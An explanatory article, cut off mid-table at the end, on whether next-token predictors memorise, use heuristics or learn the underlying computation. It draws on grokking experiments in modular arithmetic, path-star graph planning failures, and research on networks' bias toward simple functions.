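# Whether next-token prediction learns simple functions, heuristics or the underlying computation, and what grokking shows

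## Three things a next-token predictor could learn

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single symbol. Developers train the network by next-token prediction. They show it a sequence of tokens, check how much probability it gave to the token that actually followed, and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to raise that probability. They repeat this across the training data.

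Training scores only the network's predictions, so the network can reach a low error in different ways. It can memorise the answers to individual examples. It can learn heuristics, which are partial rules that help on only some inputs. Or it can carry out the underlying computation, the process that generated the data, such as adding two numbers. Large language models are hard to analyse, so much of the clearest evidence comes from very small networks, especially from grokking, in which a network answers its training examples perfectly and then, long afterwards, starts to answer unseen examples correctly.

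### The parts of a transformer

Most language models today are transformers. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues outline in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to them. In an attention layer, several attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's. In an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and, in the simplest version, replaces a negative sum with zero. Finally, the network converts the list at the last position into logits, one raw score for every possible next token, and a fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities.

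Without the attention and MLP layers, a transformer can predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best it can then do is learn how often each token follows each other token, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Predicting from these frequencies is a very simple heuristic. A prediction that depends on two earlier tokens together needs attention to bring information about them to the same position.

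For example, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to do addition on inputs of the form "a b =". It had one attention layer with four heads, one MLP layer with 512 neurons, and embeddings of 128 numbers. Attention carries information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, the neurons combine it, and the network's answer is the number with the highest logit.

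### One task, three ways to fit it

The task in that experiment was modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Clock arithmetic uses p = 12, so 11 + 2 = 1. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, so 24 + 37 is still 61, but 80 + 60 is 27, because 140 − 113 = 27.

Imagine a training set of just three sums: 24 + 37, 12 + 50 and 41 + 33. A stored table fits them with three entries and holds nothing else. A procedure fits them by adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches 113. A set of partial rules could also fit them, with each rule raising the logits of some answers by one point:

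- Parity: if a and b are both even or both odd, raise every even answer; otherwise raise every odd one.
- Last digit: add the last digits of a and b, and raise every answer that ends in the same digit as that total.
- Range: sort the numbers into blocks of five, and raise the nine answers that the two blocks allow. A number from 20 to 24 plus a number from 35 to 39 gives something from 55 to 63.

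For 24 + 37, only 61 collects all three points. No single rule picks it out, and no step anywhere adds 24 to 37.

| Sum | Right answer | Stored table | Partial rules | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 + 37 (training) | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 12 + 50 (training) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 41 + 33 (training) | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| 21 + 38 (unseen) | 59 | no entry | 59 | 59 |
| 80 + 60 (unseen) | 27 | no entry | tie between 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 110 | 27 |

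All three do equally well on the training sums. The stored table does no better than guessing on unseen sums. The rules work whenever the total is below 113, as it is for just over half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and fail on every pair whose total wraps around.

A realistic training set would contain wrapped pairs, and a network could handle them by adding rules for sums that reach 113, such as flipping the parity, taking 3 off the last digit and shifting the range down. With enough of these rules, the bag of heuristics would be right on every pair, as would a stored table with all 12,769 entries. The three networks would then give the same answer for every pair, so no test of their answers could tell them apart.

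The rules in this example suit people, who write numbers in digits. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained receives each number as a separate symbol without digits, so it would have to learn from the sums alone which symbols are even. Any partial rules such a network finds may be ones nobody would think to name.

### The function and the circuit

Two questions about a trained network are easy to confuse: whether the function it has learned is simple, and whether the circuit that produces the function is simple. The function is the input-output behaviour, here a list of 12,769 pairs with their answers. The circuit is the set of weights, neurons and attention heads that produces this behaviour. Researchers work with circuits because describing activations one at a time leaves out how the parts of a network affect one another, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

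Answering either question requires a measure of simplicity. One measure is description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a chosen language. Each answer modulo 113 takes about 6.8 bits, so a table of 12,769 random answers takes about 87,000 bits. Modular addition can be written in one line of code, so by this measure it is a very simple function, whichever network computes it.

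The length of a circuit's description has to be measured separately from that of the function it computes. A short circuit guarantees that the function has a short description, because the circuit itself describes the function (once a fixed-length explanation of how to run a circuit is added). But a function with a short description can still be computed by a long circuit. Prediction error depends only on the network's outputs, so a tangled circuit scores the same as a simple one with the same outputs. A network usually also has spare capacity, and can do the same job several times in different places. Finally, taking a remainder is a single operation in a programming language, but a transformer has to build it from weighted sums, attention and neurons that cut off at zero.

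The gap can be wide even for the exclusive-or function, or XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and has a table of only four rows. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tested every part of the network that connects input to output. They found 85 different parts, or circuits, that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. They also counted 56 distinct logical formulas for XOR that a network of that depth could implement, and each of the 85 circuits could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. Some of these circuits are surely redundant, since a working circuit may still work with an idle neuron attached. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the smallest circuits did not single out one explanation either.

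Networks trained separately on the same task can also differ internally. He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest group of neurons that carried the answer had two neurons in 10 of the networks, three in 19 and four in 1.

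*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme pair, two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on every input it can receive. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and is close to modular inside. The other came from ordinary training by gradient descent, and it splits single concepts into redundant pieces and mixes them with unrelated ones, which the paper compares to spaghetti code. This is a position paper about a toy case, so it cannot establish how common representations like this are in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives some evidence of multiplicity at larger scale, describing structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia, a family of language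 models, with up to 1.4 billion weights.

Researchers find out which parts of a network matter by ablation, which means removing or replacing a part and seeing what happens to the answers. Nanda et al. tested their account of the modular addition network this way. Performance fell to chance when they removed the components they had identified as essential, and improved slightly when they removed the rest. He et al. used replacement, copying the activity of a few neurons from a run on one sequence into a run on another and checking whether the output followed the inserted activity.

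### Grokking

The experiments that gave grokking its name began when a researcher at OpenAI went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024). The network had long since memorised its training examples, and during the extra training it became accurate on unseen ones. The word "grok" comes from the novelist Robert A. Heinlein, who used it for an understanding so complete that the observer merges with the thing observed.

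Power, Burda and colleagues then studied the effect systematically in *Grokking* (2022). They wrote out complete tables for operations on two inputs, including addition, division and polynomials modulo 97, and the composition of permutations of five objects. Each table entry became an equation of five tokens: the first input, the operation, the second input, the equals sign and the answer. In each run, they trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on a random fraction of the equations and tested it on the rest. During training, they scored it only on the answer token.

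In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the equations for division modulo 97. It reached close to perfect accuracy on that half in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the held-back half, it showed very little sign of generalisation until about step 100,000, and its accuracy came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

The long flat stretch points to memorisation rather than heuristics, because partial rules like those for 21 + 38 would have raised accuracy on unseen equations well above chance. The end state is harder to identify from the curve, since a procedure and a set of heuristics that covers every case would both give perfect accuracy. Nanda and colleagues had to reverse-engineer their network to find that it performs addition as rotation around a circle.

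The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. For permutations, with 25 to 30% of the table in training, Power and colleagues found that removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With larger fractions, the two accuracy curves rose nearly together. On the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised the training data but did not generalise within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table in training.

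Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also matters a great deal. Under it, a weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it back up. Both teams used settings that shrink each weight by a tenth of a percent per step, so a weight that gets no such push loses half its size in about 700 steps. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed for generalisation compared with most other changes they tried. It is not always necessary, since they switched it off for the division run to show how late generalisation can begin. But in Nanda and colleagues' setup, grokking did not occur without weight decay or some similar pressure on the weights. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) reports that with too little decay, the network never gets past memorising.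 With more it groks, with still more it generalises straight away, and with too much it learns nothing.

A network can also memorise and generalise at the same time. Power and colleagues gave up to 3,000 training equations wrong answers. Every run still reached 100% training accuracy, wrong answers included, and with up to about 1,000 wrong answers, accuracy on unseen equations suffered little. Such a network must have learned something general and memorised the exceptions. In a different setup, Quanta Magazine reports, a University of Maryland team's network gave correct answers once it had grokked, even for equations that had wrong answers in its training data.

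Small tables like these became the main test case largely because researchers can check everything about them. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs and tested on all the others, so their accuracy figures are exact for the whole task, whereas nobody can list all the inputs a language model might receive. The mathematics is familiar, which helps researchers recognise a procedure inside the weights. The networks also need little computing power. Power and colleagues note that the runs can be reproduced quickly on a single graphics processor, and Pearce and colleagues, who trained over a thousand models on an even simpler task, compare modular addition to the fruit fly in biology.

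In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced the delay outside arithmetic, on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. It is a separate question whether the solutions found in such small networks carry over to larger ones. Mikhail Belkin, a neural network theorist at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything today's networks do.

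## What the next-token objective rewards

Language models and the networks that researchers train on modular addition usually learn from the same loss, cross-entropy. For a single token, the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 when q is 1, about 0.69 nats when q is 0.5, and about 4.6 nats when q is 0.01. A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. Training lowers the average loss over the training data.

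### The minimum of the loss

Let p(c) be how often a context c occurs, p(x | c) how often token x follows it, and q(x | c) the probability that the network gives to x. The average loss per token is

L = −Σ p(c) p(x | c) ln q(x | c),

where the sum runs over all contexts and tokens. Since ln q = ln p − ln(p/q), the loss splits into two parts:

L = −Σ p(c) p(x | c) ln p(x | c) + Σ p(c) p(x | c) ln [p(x | c) / q(x | c)].

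The first term is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that would remain even if you knew every frequency exactly. If "heads" and "tails" follow "The coin landed on" equally often, no predictor can average less than 0.69 nats there. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the network. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p in every context that occurs. Training can reduce only the divergence.

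The minimum therefore fixes the network's output probabilities only in contexts that occur, since p(c) is zero in all others. It doesn't determine the circuit that computes those probabilities, because the formula contains only p and q. A complete stored table for modular addition, for example, has the same loss as an addition procedure.

Partial rules that nearly always work come very close to the minimum. Suppose that a computation on the context always determines the next token, so that the entropy is zero. A network that carries out the computation has a loss of 0. A heuristic that is certain and right in 99% of contexts, and gives the right token a probability of 0.5 in the rest, has a loss of 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007 nats per token. The cost rises if the heuristic is confidently wrong in the hard cases:

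| Probability given to the right token in the hard 1% | Loss per token, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.023 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 |
| 0.0001 | 0.092 |

A heuristic that makes less confident predictions where it fails is therefore almost as good as the full computation by this measure. The remaining 0.007 nats still matter to training because, in this idealised case, they are the only source of further gradient, the signal used to adjust each weight. In real text, this small signal competes with the gradients from everything else the network has yet to learn.

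### The compression argument

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the best-known case that good prediction nevertheless requires a model of the world. According to the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he told NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a network that compresses the correlations in text really well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel the same month that a model has to understand "the underlying reality" behind a token to predict it well.

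Sutskever speaks of compression because any next-token predictor can serve as a compressor. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, uses about −log₂ q bits to encode a token to which the predictor gave probability q, so a lower loss means a smaller file. He told Huang that if you compress the data really well, "you must extract all the hidden secrets which ...".

In its strongest form, the argument is that long passages of text rarely repeat, so a stored table is little help with new ones. Heuristics do better, but each makes some errors, and varied text requires more and more rules to handle the exceptions. If a character in a story walks to the kitchen, sends her brother to the garden and then follows him, separate rules for "walks to", "sends" and "follows" would have to cover every combination, whereas a network that tracks where everyone is can use that one record for all of them. As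 the divergence approaches zero, the network has to get even the rare cases right. Sutskever's example is a detective novel whose last page reads "that person's name is". A reader would have to put the clues together to predict the next word reliably.

He also cites an early OpenAI result in which researchers trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a neuron that corresponded to a review's sentiment. They gave the network no sentiment labels, so the objective can clearly produce features that matter beyond the next character. But sentiment is a coarse property, and a network could estimate it with a heuristic such as counting positive and negative words.

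Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* reports that some researchers attribute the success of language models largely to "approximate retrieval" from memorised training data. She also describes a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

The compression argument depends on three assumptions that the loss formula does not supply.

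Next-token prediction favours the real process over heuristics only if the data contain enough cases in which they disagree. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions. Malignant lesions in its dataset were more often photographed beside a ruler, and the network learned to treat a ruler as a sign of malignancy. More photographs of the same kind would have strengthened that rule. Text has similar gaps, and a model might guess the culprit in many detective novels from genre conventions. Two processes that would produce exactly the same text have the same loss, so the objective cannot favour the true one.

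Sutskever later told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that pre-training data is finite and that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He also wondered whether a given mistake might come from something the data happened to support less well. These remarks suggest that real models may be far from the near-perfect prediction that his earlier claim was about, though they don't contradict that claim.

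To learn the underlying process, a network must be able to express it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) sets out the usual defence of this objective, which is that the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A sufficiently expressive next-token predictor can therefore represent any distribution over sequences, including one that requires planning. A transformer may not be expressive enough, because it has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token.

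Too much capacity is also a problem for the argument. A training set is only a sample, and most long contexts occur in it once, so a network can minimise the loss on that sample by memorising every continuation. Power and colleagues' networks had enough capacity to memorise their tables, and did so long before they generalised. If training never repeats a text, memorising one text doesn't help predict the next, so training favours more general solutions more strongly.

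Training must find a network that implements the underlying process. Networks tend to learn simple functions, which helps if the process is simple by the same measure. But gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, and it can only follow improvements available from the current weights. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task to show that training can fail even when the right solution is easy to state and well within the network's capacity.

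### Teacher forcing and the path-star graph

During training, a language model receives the correct earlier tokens as input, even where it would have predicted different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It lets the model train on every position of a text at once and keeps early mistakes out of the input for later predictions. When the model generates text, it receives its own earlier tokens instead.

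A common criticism of next-token prediction is that even a low error rate adds up as the model generates text. If a model makes an error on 1% of tokens, it has a more than 86% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. But as Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, this assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well and makes only occasional errors, which a program that checked its work and backtracked could repair. They worry instead that teacher forcing can prevent the model from learning an accurate predictor at all.

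Their task uses a path-star graph, in which several arms of equal length lead away from one central node. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the start (the centre) and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write out the path from start to goal. Take a small case with two arms:

- 7 → 3 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 8 → 1 → 5

If the goal is 4, the answer is 7, 3, 9, 4. The only real choice is between 3 and 8, and it is easy to make by working backwards from 4, since 9 leads to 4, 3 leads to 9, and 7 leads to 3.

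Under teacher forcing, training tends to go differently:

1. To predict 9, the model receives the correct previous node, 3. It only has to find the connection that begins with 3 and copy the other end. The same lookup turns 9 into 4.
2. The model learns this lookup quickly, and the loss on those nodes falls to almost nothing. They then provide almost no gradient, although they spell out the very path that the model would need to trace backwards.
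3. Only the first node, 3, is left to teach the model about the goal. The lookup cannot find it, because 7 leads to both 3 and 8.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

The first node is hard to learn by itself because the model has to chain several backward lookups, and one wrong lookup makes the chain end at an unrelated node. Partial progress is therefore not rewarded. With 10 candidate operations for each of 5 steps, there would be 100,000 possible chains. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps, under assumptions that include this all-or-nothing feedback.

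The objective favours the right solution here by a wide margin. In the small case above, a model that guesses the first node and looks up the rest has a loss of ln 2 over three predicted nodes, or 0.23 nats per token, which is over thirty times the 0.007 nats in the earlier example. The model still gets stuck, so the size of the reward for a computation is a poor guide to whether training will find it.

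Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 model, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of a single shape, with node labels from 0 to 99, and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. Accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of arms, the same as choosing an arm at random. To test their explanation, they gave the models a randomly chosen first node. The models followed that node's arm almost every time, wherever it led, except on graphs with many arms, where training was difficult.

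The models did fit the training graphs perfectly. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), which also found chance-level accuracy on this task, explains that they memorise the first node for each training graph. This looks like the early phase of grokking, and Bachmann and Nagarajan trained their less compute-intensive models for up to 500 passes through the data to see whether they would generalise, but they did not. This makes late generalisation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since Power and colleagues' best-known run took about a thousand times longer to generalise than to memorise.

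### Remedies, and a different diagnosis

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two changes. In the first, the model wrote the path backwards, from goal to start, so that each node followed from the previous one by a single lookup. Even models trained from scratch then solved the task. The second was "teacherless" training, which replaces the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless placeholder, so that the model has to work out the whole path from the graph. In most cases the models could not even fit the training data. On some of the easier graphs, though, they learned the task and generalised. They learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, which is consistent with working backwards from the goal.

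*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes another objective, predicting the model's internal states, to encourage the model to compress what it has read. Its results on path-star graphs are promising but, in its own words, not conclusive. It also notes that the original fixed set of 200,000 graphs is harder to learn from than the fresh graphs some other studies used in every batch.

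Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes that the shortcut is the main problem. He trained small transformers with eight layers on 100 million fresh graphs, so memorising was no use. With the original form of the task they still failed, even on graphs of only nine nodes. He then found several modest changes that made the task learnable on small graphs:

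- hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier nodes during training
- training the model to rank all the coming nodes in order, instead of predicting only the next one
- asking for the path to a random node on the arm, instead of always the last one
- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths
- training on branching trees and testing on path-star graphs.

Several of these leave the shortcut fully available. Frydenlund argues that they all give the model smaller versions of the problem. A model that has learned to go back two steps can build on that to go back three. In the original task, every arm has the same length and the goal is always at the end, so these smaller problems occur only in the later nodes of the answer, where the nodes already revealed make them trivial. He calls this supervision adulteration, meaning that extra information in the input stops the model from learning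 what it otherwise would from the target.

He also questions whether the difficulty has much to do with planning. In one experiment, the models first had to write out the first and last node of each arm as pairs, in sorted order. They could find and sort the nodes, but they succeeded in only 4 of 80 runs because they couldn't match each first node to its last node. At that point the models only had to follow connections, without choosing between arms.

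The order of the connections in the input also matters, because a transformer of this kind passes information only from earlier positions to later ones. When Frydenlund listed each arm's connections in their natural order, still interleaved with those of other arms, models could learn small cases without any other change.

Frydenlund's results refute the claim that teacher forcing cannot teach this task, but not the narrower claim that a network may never learn a computation that would lower its loss unless the data lets it learn intermediate steps first. All his remedies stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous, and he does not explain why the smaller sub-problems are necessary.

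*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that models given ordinary next-token training began to learn to plan on a tree-shaped task where they could not infer the next node from the nodes already revealed. This suggests that the shortcut of inferring it that way, when available, hinders learning to plan. Training models to predict several future tokens at once still worked better.

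It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model might learn to write contrived resolutions to stories because it never learned to plan the backstory first, but they did not test this. Frydenlund thinks natural tasks are less vulnerable, since the failure disappears after minor changes to the data. Text contains problems of many sizes, which favours his view, but he did not test it on text either.

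### Why a longer method can be easier to learn

If training depends on steps the network can learn one at a time, the most efficient procedure may not be the easiest to learn. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues tested this with shortest-path problems in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025). Their graphs had up to seven layers, with up to six nodes in each inner layer and a length from 1 to 5 for each connection. A small transformer with 28.5 million weights had to find a shortest route from the first layer to the last. Without intermediate steps, it did not learn to solve large unseen graphs, even after about 340,000 examples.

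Alberghi and colleagues then trained models on worked solutions, or traces, that list partial routes and their costs before giving the answer. All the traces were correct, but they explored the graph in different orders. An efficient trace goes layer by layer and finds the lowest-cost route to each node before moving on. A depth-first trace follows one route as far as possible, then goes back to try others, and often has to revise earlier costs. In a third kind, each next step is random. The models trained on equal numbers of tokens, up to 128 million.

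| Type of trace | Average number of steps | Accuracy on new graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | 58 | highest |
| Layer by layer | 33 | second |
| Random order | 43 | lowest of the three orders |
| Layer by layer, every step written twice | 65 | slightly below the version without repeats |

The depth-first models performed better even though they trained on about a third fewer graphs, because their traces were longer. When both kinds of model trained on about 200,000 graphs, the gap widened. Trace length alone doesn't explain the advantage, since the doubled traces were even longer and did not help.

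Alberghi and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how much probability the models gave to the tokens they chose. Models trained on depth-first traces were the most confident. Each step in these traces usually continues the one just before it, which makes the next step easier to predict. But some of that confidence may come from the data itself. When several partial routes of the same length were available, their order in the traces was random, and such ties are probably more common in a layer-by-layer search. The layer-by-layer traces would then have higher entropy, so even a perfect predictor would be less confident about the next token. Lower confidence would therefore not by itself show that the method is harder to learn.

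The depth-first models often improved abruptly near the start of their second pass through the data. The share of steps whose stated cost matched the route rose from 33% to 97%, and the share built on the best partial routes rose from 50% to 98%. The training loss also dropped suddenly, unlike in grokking, where models already have a perfect score on their training examples before the abrupt improvement.

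The setting is artificial, with its own small vocabulary and a single kind of problem, but it shows another way that two meanings of "simple" can conflict. The network learned the procedure with more predictable steps, although the layer-by-layer method takes fewer steps.

### Signals from later tokens

Next-token training can produce computation that is useful for tokens beyond the next one, although the path-star failure might suggest otherwise. Attention lets later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones, so the loss on a later token can change the earlier computation.

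Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied features that an optimal predictor of the next token would not need. A feature here is a property of the input that a simple linear readout can recover from the network's internal numbers. For any position and layer, they divide the training gradient into three components that add up to the whole:

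- Direct learning comes from the loss on the immediate next token, by way of the numbers at that position.
- Pre-caching comes from the loss on later tokens, by way of attention to that position.
- Circuit sharing comes from everything that bypasses that position. It still matters there because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so something learned for one place also runs in the others.

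Rofin and colleagues tested this by blocking some of the gradients during training. In one toy task, the network reads a series of random tokens and then has to produce the token that most often followed "A". Noticing that the previous token was "A" does not help it predict the next token in the series, which is random, but it needs that information for the final answer. When the researchers blocked the gradients that flow from later tokens back to earlier positions, the network could not learn the task. In a network trained on Othello moves, pre-caching and circuit sharing also helped form a record of squares that did not affect the next legal move, though this record was less accurate than the one for squares that did.

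They also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. Blocking the backward flow raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. That gap of 0.76 is more than a hundred times the 0.007 in the example of the 99% heuristic, so much of what these models learned depended on signals from later tokens. Basic grammatical features developed about equally well either way, but a feature for the position of a passage within its story depended more on pre-caching.

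These results are compatible with the path-star failure. A later token can shape earlier computation only while the loss on that token can still be reduced. In the path-star task, the lookup removes that loss early on. The task with the letter "A" has no such shortcut, because the tokens already revealed do not replace the earlier step of identifying what followed "A".

Pre-caching is also different from planning ahead. Rofin and colleagues switched off individual features in Gemma 2, a Google language model, and measured the ratio between the effect on the next token and the effect on later ones. Features with a very high or very low ratio were more often related to code and other formal text. They then trained a simple readout to guess tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The features with the most influence on later predictions contributed less to those guesses than features that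 mainly served the next token. Rofin and colleagues conclude that a model can anticipate coming words largely because what helps it predict one word often helps with the words after it.

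## Why networks favour simple functions, and learn them first

Many functions usually fit the same training data equally well, so minimising the loss doesn't determine which one a network learns. For example, a function that turns seven bits (0s or 1s) into one bit has 2^7 = 128 possible inputs. If a network trains on 64 of them, its answers on the other 64 could be anything, so 2^64 functions, or about 18 billion billion, fit the training data perfectly. Almost all of these get only about half of the unseen answers right. Networks often do much better, so something besides the loss must steer them towards functions that generalise. Researchers call any such tendency an inductive bias.

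### What random weights compute

Part of the bias exists before training begins. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez et al., 2018) studies the map from each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function. For example, if the last neuron adds a large negative constant to its sum, the network outputs 0 for every input, almost regardless of the other weights. If you draw the weights at random, the probability P(f) of getting a particular function f depends on how much of the space of weights produces f.

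Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue that this probability has a ceiling:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, a function whose shortest program is 10 bits longer has an upper bound about 1,000 times lower.

The bound comes from a compression argument. Given the probabilities of all the functions, you can build a code in which f takes about −log₂ P(f) bits, just as arithmetic coding does for tokens. A short program can compute those probabilities, because it only needs to contain the network's layout and the rule for drawing the weights. The program and the code for f together describe f, so the shortest description of f is at most about −log₂ P(f) bits plus the fixed length of the program. Rearranging gives the bound with a = 1, so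 a function that random weights produce often must be simple.

The reverse need not be true, since a simple function can also be rare. The bound would hold even for a network with no bias. If all 2^128 functions of seven bits were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2^−128, and all would satisfy the bound, because a table can describe any of them in 128 bits plus a fixed amount. As Valle-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, the theory does not prove that a map is biased. It gives the form a bias would take, and experiments have to show that there is one.

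Those experiments need a substitute for K, because no program can find the shortest program for every function. The usual choice is Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is related to the compression used in ZIP files. Researchers list a function's outputs for all inputs in a fixed order, which gives a 128-bit string for a function of seven bits, and count roughly how many new patterns appear along the string. "Always answer 0" gives 128 zeros, and "copy the first bit" gives 64 zeros and then 64 ones, so both score very low. A random table of outputs scores high because new patterns keep appearing. The measure can overestimate a function's complexity, since a short program can produce a string that looks random.

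All of this concerns the function a network computes, not the circuit that computes it. A simple function may be common because many different weight settings compute it, some with simple circuits and others with complicated ones.

### What happens when the bias is weaker

Even if networks are more likely to produce simple functions, some other property could be the reason they generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by changing the strength of the bias towards simple functions. They used networks whose neurons apply tanh, an S-shaped function, and varied σ, the spread of the random starting weights. When σ is large, these networks enter a chaotic regime, where slightly different inputs can produce very different outputs, and the bias weakens.

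Mingard and colleagues used networks with ten layers of 40 neurons to compute functions of seven bits. To measure the bias, they drew 100 million random settings of the weights. They then trained networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 inputs, stopping as soon as each network fitted them all, and tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, networks with σ = 8 generalised much worse than networks with σ = 1. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the networks with σ = 1 typically learned simpler ones. A function picked at random from all those that fitted the training data did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

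The networks with σ = 8 were still heavily biased towards simple functions, and Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. With σ = 1, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^−K, so the two effects cancel, and random weights are about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. If the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity 100 would together be about a trillion times as likely as those of complexity 20.

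Mingard and colleagues also discarded any function above a set complexity limit. Raising that limit beyond the target's complexity hardly changed the error with σ = 1, but steadily increased it for the unbiased learner. So the ability to express complex functions adds little error if a network rarely produces them.

Gradient descent does not draw weights at random, so it might not share this bias. In the preprint of the same work, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) compare gradient descent with a procedure that draws random weights and keeps only those that fit the training data. In their seven-bit networks, gradient descent arrived at each function roughly as often as this procedure did. They also cite an earlier comparison with similar results on many datasets and architectures.

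The bias helps only if the target is simple. On very complex targets, the networks did poorly with either value of σ. Averaged over all possible targets, no learner does better than any other. The networks were also small and gave yes-or-no answers, so the exact cancellation may not carry over to a language model.

### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is another measure of simplicity, besides description length. It is how often changing one part of the input changes the output, averaged over inputs. For a function of bits, it is the share of all possible single-bit flips, across every input, that change the output.

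A majority vote of three bits has eight possible inputs, each with three bits that can be flipped, which gives 24 flips. On 000 and 111, no single flip changes the result. The other six inputs are split two to one, and flipping either of the two bits in the majority changes the result. So 12 of the 24 flips change the result, a sensitivity of 0.5. With seven bits, a single flip can change the result only on the 70 inputs that are split four to three, and the sensitivity is lower. Parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even, has a sensitivity of 1 because every flip changes the result.

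| Function of seven bits | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first bit | 0.14 |
| Majority vote | 0.31 |
| Table of random answers | about 0.5 |
| Parity | 1 |

Modular addition is as sensitive as parity. If you replace a with another number from 0 to 112 and leave b alone, the answer always changes, because the old and new totals differ by between 1 and 112, and they would have to differ by a multiple of 113 to have the same remainder. The even-or-odd rule from the first section is less sensitive, because about half of all replacements leave its output unchanged.

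Parity and modular addition are simple by description length but as complex as possible by sensitivity. Vasudeva and colleagues argue that transformers tend to learn functions of low sensitivity. If so, modular addition could be hard for a transformer to learn even though one line of code describes it.

Parity is also hard to learn step by step because, as in the path-star task, partial progress does not improve the network's predictions. If eight bits determine the answer, a network that has found seven of them still does no better than guessing, since the eighth can always reverse the result.

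Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, show that training can fail to find a simple solution to parity. They wrote a program that computes parity and compiled it into the weights of a transformer. They also trained transformers from random weights, some with the ordinary loss and some with a loss that also penalises the description length of the weights. All the transformers answered every training example correctly, but they differed on longer inputs.

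| Starting weights | Loss | Description of the weights, in bits | Accuracy on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
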